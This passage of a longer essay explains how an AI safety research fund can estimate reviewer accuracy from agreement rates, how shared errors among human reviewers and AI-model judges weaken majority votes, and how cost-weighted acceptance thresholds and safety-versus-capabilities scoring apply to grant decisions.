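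A fund could estimate its error rates by checking its first decisions against a more careful reading. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, with records from a US medical centre where two people had independently screened the abstracts and then the full texts. A safety fund would need to include proposals that every reviewer had rejected, or it would miss the mistakes they had all made. To measure a sensitivity of about 80 per cent to within 10 percentage points, it would need about 61 true safety proposals. If 30 per cent of applications are truly safety research, it would have to read about 205 random applications carefully to find that many. It would need only about 88 applications to measure specificity equally well.

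### What agreement says about accuracy

Most funds have no carefully checked sample, but many have several reviews of each proposal. If reviewers make independent errors, their rate of agreement is enough to estimate their accuracy. Suppose two reviewers each have a probability *p* of being right about a two-way choice. They agree when both are right or when both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

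*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

The safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed on 53 per cent of comparisons before discussion, which implies an accuracy of 62 per cent. Their confident judgements after discussion had 68 per cent agreement, which implies 80 per cent. (The equation has a second solution, in which the reviewers are wrong equally often, so one has to assume that they do better than chance.)

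Both estimates are rough. When agreement is close to 50 per cent, a small change in it means a large change in accuracy. The margin of error on the 53 per cent agreement runs from no better than chance to about 58 per cent, which would imply an accuracy of 70 per cent. For the confident judgements, the plausible range of accuracy is at least as wide as 69 to 88 per cent.

Accuracy is also meaningful only if there is a right answer. The raters Baig and colleagues recruited sometimes disagreed only because they valued different qualities, and in those cases neither was necessarily wrong. They were also comparing safety proposals with one another, so the 62 and 80 per cent figures do not estimate how well they would distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

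### What happens when reviewers share errors

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give a formula for agreement that doesn't assume independent errors. If two raters have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and are wrong together at a rate *e*₁₂, then

*a* = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂.

One reviewer misclassified four of the ten invented proposals, and the other misclassified the same four and one more. The formula gives an agreement rate of 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.8, or 90 per cent. A fund that assumed the reviewers' errors were independent would conclude that both were 95 per cent accurate, when their actual accuracies were 60 and 50 per cent.

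Even modest overlap spoils the estimate. If both raters have error rate *e*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the formula becomes

*a* = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *ρ*).

If the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, agreement of 68 per cent implies an accuracy of 72 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.36, the same agreement implies an accuracy of 50 per cent, so the raters could be doing no better than guessing. If agreement is 53 per cent, a correlation of 0.06 is enough to reduce the implied accuracy to 50 per cent.

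Disagreement between reviewers sets an upper limit on their accuracy. When two reviewers give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy can't exceed (1 + *a*)/2, where *a* is the share of cases on which they agree. If they agree 53 per cent of the time, the limit is 76.5 per cent, whether or not their errors are correlated.

More reviewers help if their errors are independent. With three, there are three rates of agreement and three unknown accuracies, so the accuracies can be calculated even if they differ. For example, agreement of 74, 66 and 62 per cent between the three pairs implies accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent. Without independence, three reviewers produce four equations (one for each pair and one for all three) with seven unknowns. Platanios and colleagues choose the solution in which the errors are as independent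 as possible, and their estimates came within a few percentage points of the truth on two sets of real data. But some of their classifiers used different evidence, such as the spelling of a phrase and the words around it. A fund's reviewers all read the same proposal, so they have more opportunity to make the same mistake.

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they evaluate several tests for a disease and none is certain to be right. They use latent class models, which treat each patient's true condition as unknown and estimate it together with the tests' accuracy. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring dependence between tests can bias estimates of accuracy and the base rate. Tests may share errors because they measure the same substance, or because they all miss mild cases. Some newer models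 include terms for pairs of tests that tend to err together. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, evaluated a version for cases where nobody knows in advance which tests those are.

These methods can't remove an error that all the reviewers share. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, rely on the fact that when raters' errors are independent, the covariance between any two raters' votes is the product of two numbers, one for each rater. With four or more reviewers, a fund could check whether its votes fit this pattern, and a bad fit might reveal a group of reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes. But suppose every reviewer responds to whether a proposal sounds like safety research rather than whether it is. If the reviewers are otherwise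 independent, their votes will still fit the pattern, and the fund will have measured how well they recognise proposals that sound like safety research. It can discover this problem only by checking their votes on some proposals whose correct labels it knows.

### How much errors overlap in practice

The best recent measurements come from AI models used as judges, which choose the better of two answers from a chatbot. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on two sets of examples with known preferences. The last column is what a majority of three would achieve if their errors were independent:

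| Test | Average judge | Error correlation | Majority of three | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 93% | 98% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 68% | 80% |

On the second test, the majority did slightly worse than the average judge. On RewardBench, all three judges made the same error nearly eight times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

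On the second test, Hossain and colleagues raised the majority's accuracy from 67 to 71 per cent by adding five weaker open models to six leading ones, because the weaker models made different mistakes. Using leading models from several companies didn't help in the same way, since they shared errors about as much as Google's models did with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more errors, but it found more shared errors among models from the same developer than among others. A fund that uses AI reviewers shouldn't count three agreeing models as three independent opinions, even if different companies made them.

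Human reviewers also share errors. In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, two readers together found 97.5 per cent of the relevant abstracts but rejected only 68.7 per cent of the irrelevant ones, which suggests that a pair kept an abstract if either reader wanted it. Under that rule, readers whose errors were independent would have rejected 62.7 per cent of the irrelevant abstracts. These results imply a correlation of about 0.36 between the readers' false acceptances, but only about 0.06 between their misses. Readers seem to have wrongly accepted the same irrelevant abstracts but missed different relevant ones. If safety reviewers are similar, a second reader would be good at finding safety research that the first missed, but less useful for catching capabilities projects that look like safety research.

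### A fund with 200 proposals

Suppose a fund receives 200 proposals, of which 60 are safety research and 140 are not. Each reviewer has a sensitivity and specificity of 80 per cent. The fund can use one reviewer or take the majority vote of three.

If three reviewers are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and judge independently, their majority verdict is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 per cent. Suppose instead that on a random half of the proposals all three reason the same way and reach the same verdict, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and that they judge the other half independently. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and the majority is wrong 15.2 per cent of the time, the average of 20 and 10.4.

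| Reviewers | Safety proposals rejected | Other proposals accepted | Total mistakes | Accepted proposals that are safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | 28 | 40 | 63% |
| Three, independent errors | 6 | 15 | 21 | 79% |
| Three, half their verdicts shared | 9 | 21 | 30 | 71% |
| Three, errors always in pairs | 18 | 42 | 60 | 50% |

With independent errors, the two extra reviewers prevent about 19 mistakes. With half their verdicts shared, they prevent about 10 for the same cost.

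The last row is the worst case for a majority vote. Each reviewer is still right 80 per cent of the time, but whenever one is wrong about a proposal, exactly one other is wrong too, and the two outvote the third. The error correlation is 0.375, lower than in the row above, yet the panel makes twice as many mistakes. Real errors would hardly ever follow this pattern so closely, but a milder version could occur if two of the three reviewers belonged to the same school of thought. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that the overall correlation wasn't enough to predict how well a vote would work, and that it also mattered which judges shared errors.

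A fund could also badly misjudge its own performance. The reviewers who share half their verdicts agree with each other 84 per cent of the time. If the fund assumed they judged independently, it would estimate that each was 91 per cent accurate and expect the majority to misclassify about 4 proposals in 200, when it would actually misclassify 30.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far every mistake has counted equally. A fund that fears speeding up AI may think it much worse to pay for capabilities research than to miss a good safety project, while a fund with plenty of money and few good applicants may think the opposite. Let *F* be the cost of funding a capabilities project, *M* the cost of rejecting a good safety project, and *q* the probability that a particular proposal is good safety research. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*, and rejecting it has an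 expected cost of *qM*. The fund should accept when the first is smaller, which means when

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If funding capabilities research and rejecting safety research are equally bad, a fund would approve any proposal that is more than 50 per cent likely to be safety research. If funding capabilities research is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75 per cent.

It may be easier to estimate the costs from their parts. Suppose the grant money would do an amount of good *G* if the fund spent it elsewhere, a good safety project would produce a benefit *B*, and a capabilities project would do harm *H*. The threshold is then

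(*G* + *H*) / (*B* + *H*).

If *G* is 1 and *B* is 4, a fund that thinks capabilities research wastes money but does no harm (*H* = 0) should accept any proposal with more than a 25 per cent chance of being good safety research. The threshold rises to 50 per cent if *H* is 2 and to 75 per cent if *H* is 8. Two funds with the same reviewers could therefore rightly make opposite decisions about the same proposal. Both *B* and *H* should include only what the grant would change. *H* is small if a company would do the same capabilities research anyway, and *B* is small if another funder would support the safety project.

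The threshold determines how many votes a fund should require. In the example with 200 proposals, a single acceptance raises the probability that a proposal is safety research from 30 to 63 per cent. Two acceptances and one rejection from independent reviewers also give 63 per cent, because each rejection cancels one acceptance. Three acceptances give 96 per cent. A fund with a threshold of 50 per cent should therefore follow the majority, and one with a threshold of 75 per cent should require unanimity. A fund that requires unanimity would reject 29 of the 60 safety proposals but accept only one of the others. If each capabilities grant counts as three mistakes, the total is 33 mistakes, compared with 50 for a majority vote.

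Shared errors undermine this remedy too. If the three reviewers share half their verdicts, a project they all accept has only a 73 per cent chance of being safety research. That is below the 75 per cent threshold, so the fund would need another kind of evidence before accepting the project, such as a pilot result or an opinion from someone outside the reviewers' circle.

### Projects that are partly both

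Giving a project a probability of being safety research makes sense only if every project is either safety or capabilities research. The Alignment Project funded one that could count as both. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the result of training easier to predict and steer towards aligned behaviour. They will also test whether a related change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance. The aim is safety, but developers who want stronger models would also welcome a faster optimiser. A reviewer's estimate that the project has a 60 per cent chance of being safety research would therefore not be very useful.

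*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends looking at the balance between safety and capabilities instead. A method that makes a model safer without making it generally more capable clearly improves that balance. If a method makes a model safer only by making it more capable, its overall effect is harder to judge, because greater capabilities can help or harm safety. The paper's example is anomaly detection, in which a model recognises inputs unlike those it was trained on. More accurate models tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection without raising accuracy.

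A fund can apply this idea by estimating a project's safety benefit *S* and capability benefit *C*, each with a range, and calculating

*D* = *S* − *wC*.

The weight *w* is how many points of safety benefit the fund would give up to avoid one point of capability benefit. Suppose reviewers put a project like the optimiser at 5 for safety and 4 for capabilities, with a standard deviation of 2 for each estimate and independent errors. The standard deviation of *D* is then 2√(1 + *w*²). If *D* follows a normal distribution, the results for three weights are:

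| Weight on capabilities | Estimated difference | Standard deviation | Chance that the difference is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.2 | 91% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 2 | −3 | 4.5 | 25% |

The reviewers' forecasts are the same in every row. If a fund lets each reviewer choose a weight, differences in their values will produce disagreement that looks like noise. The fund should therefore choose the weight itself and ask reviewers only for *S* and *C*.

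The fund should also expect its highest estimates to be too high, because the projects at the top of a ranking are partly those whose errors happened to be favourable. The usual correction moves each estimate towards the average for all applications. If the average difference is *m* and the estimates have reliability *R*, the corrected value is

*m* + *R*(*D* − *m*).

The pool's average score plays the same role here as the base rate does for a yes-or-no label. The reliability calculated earlier for a difference between two fairly reliable scores was 0.33. At that reliability, a project that reviewers score at 5 has a corrected value of only 1 in a pool averaging −1, but 3 in a pool averaging 2. If the two pools belonged to different funds that both required a corrected value of at least 2, only the second fund should pay for the project.
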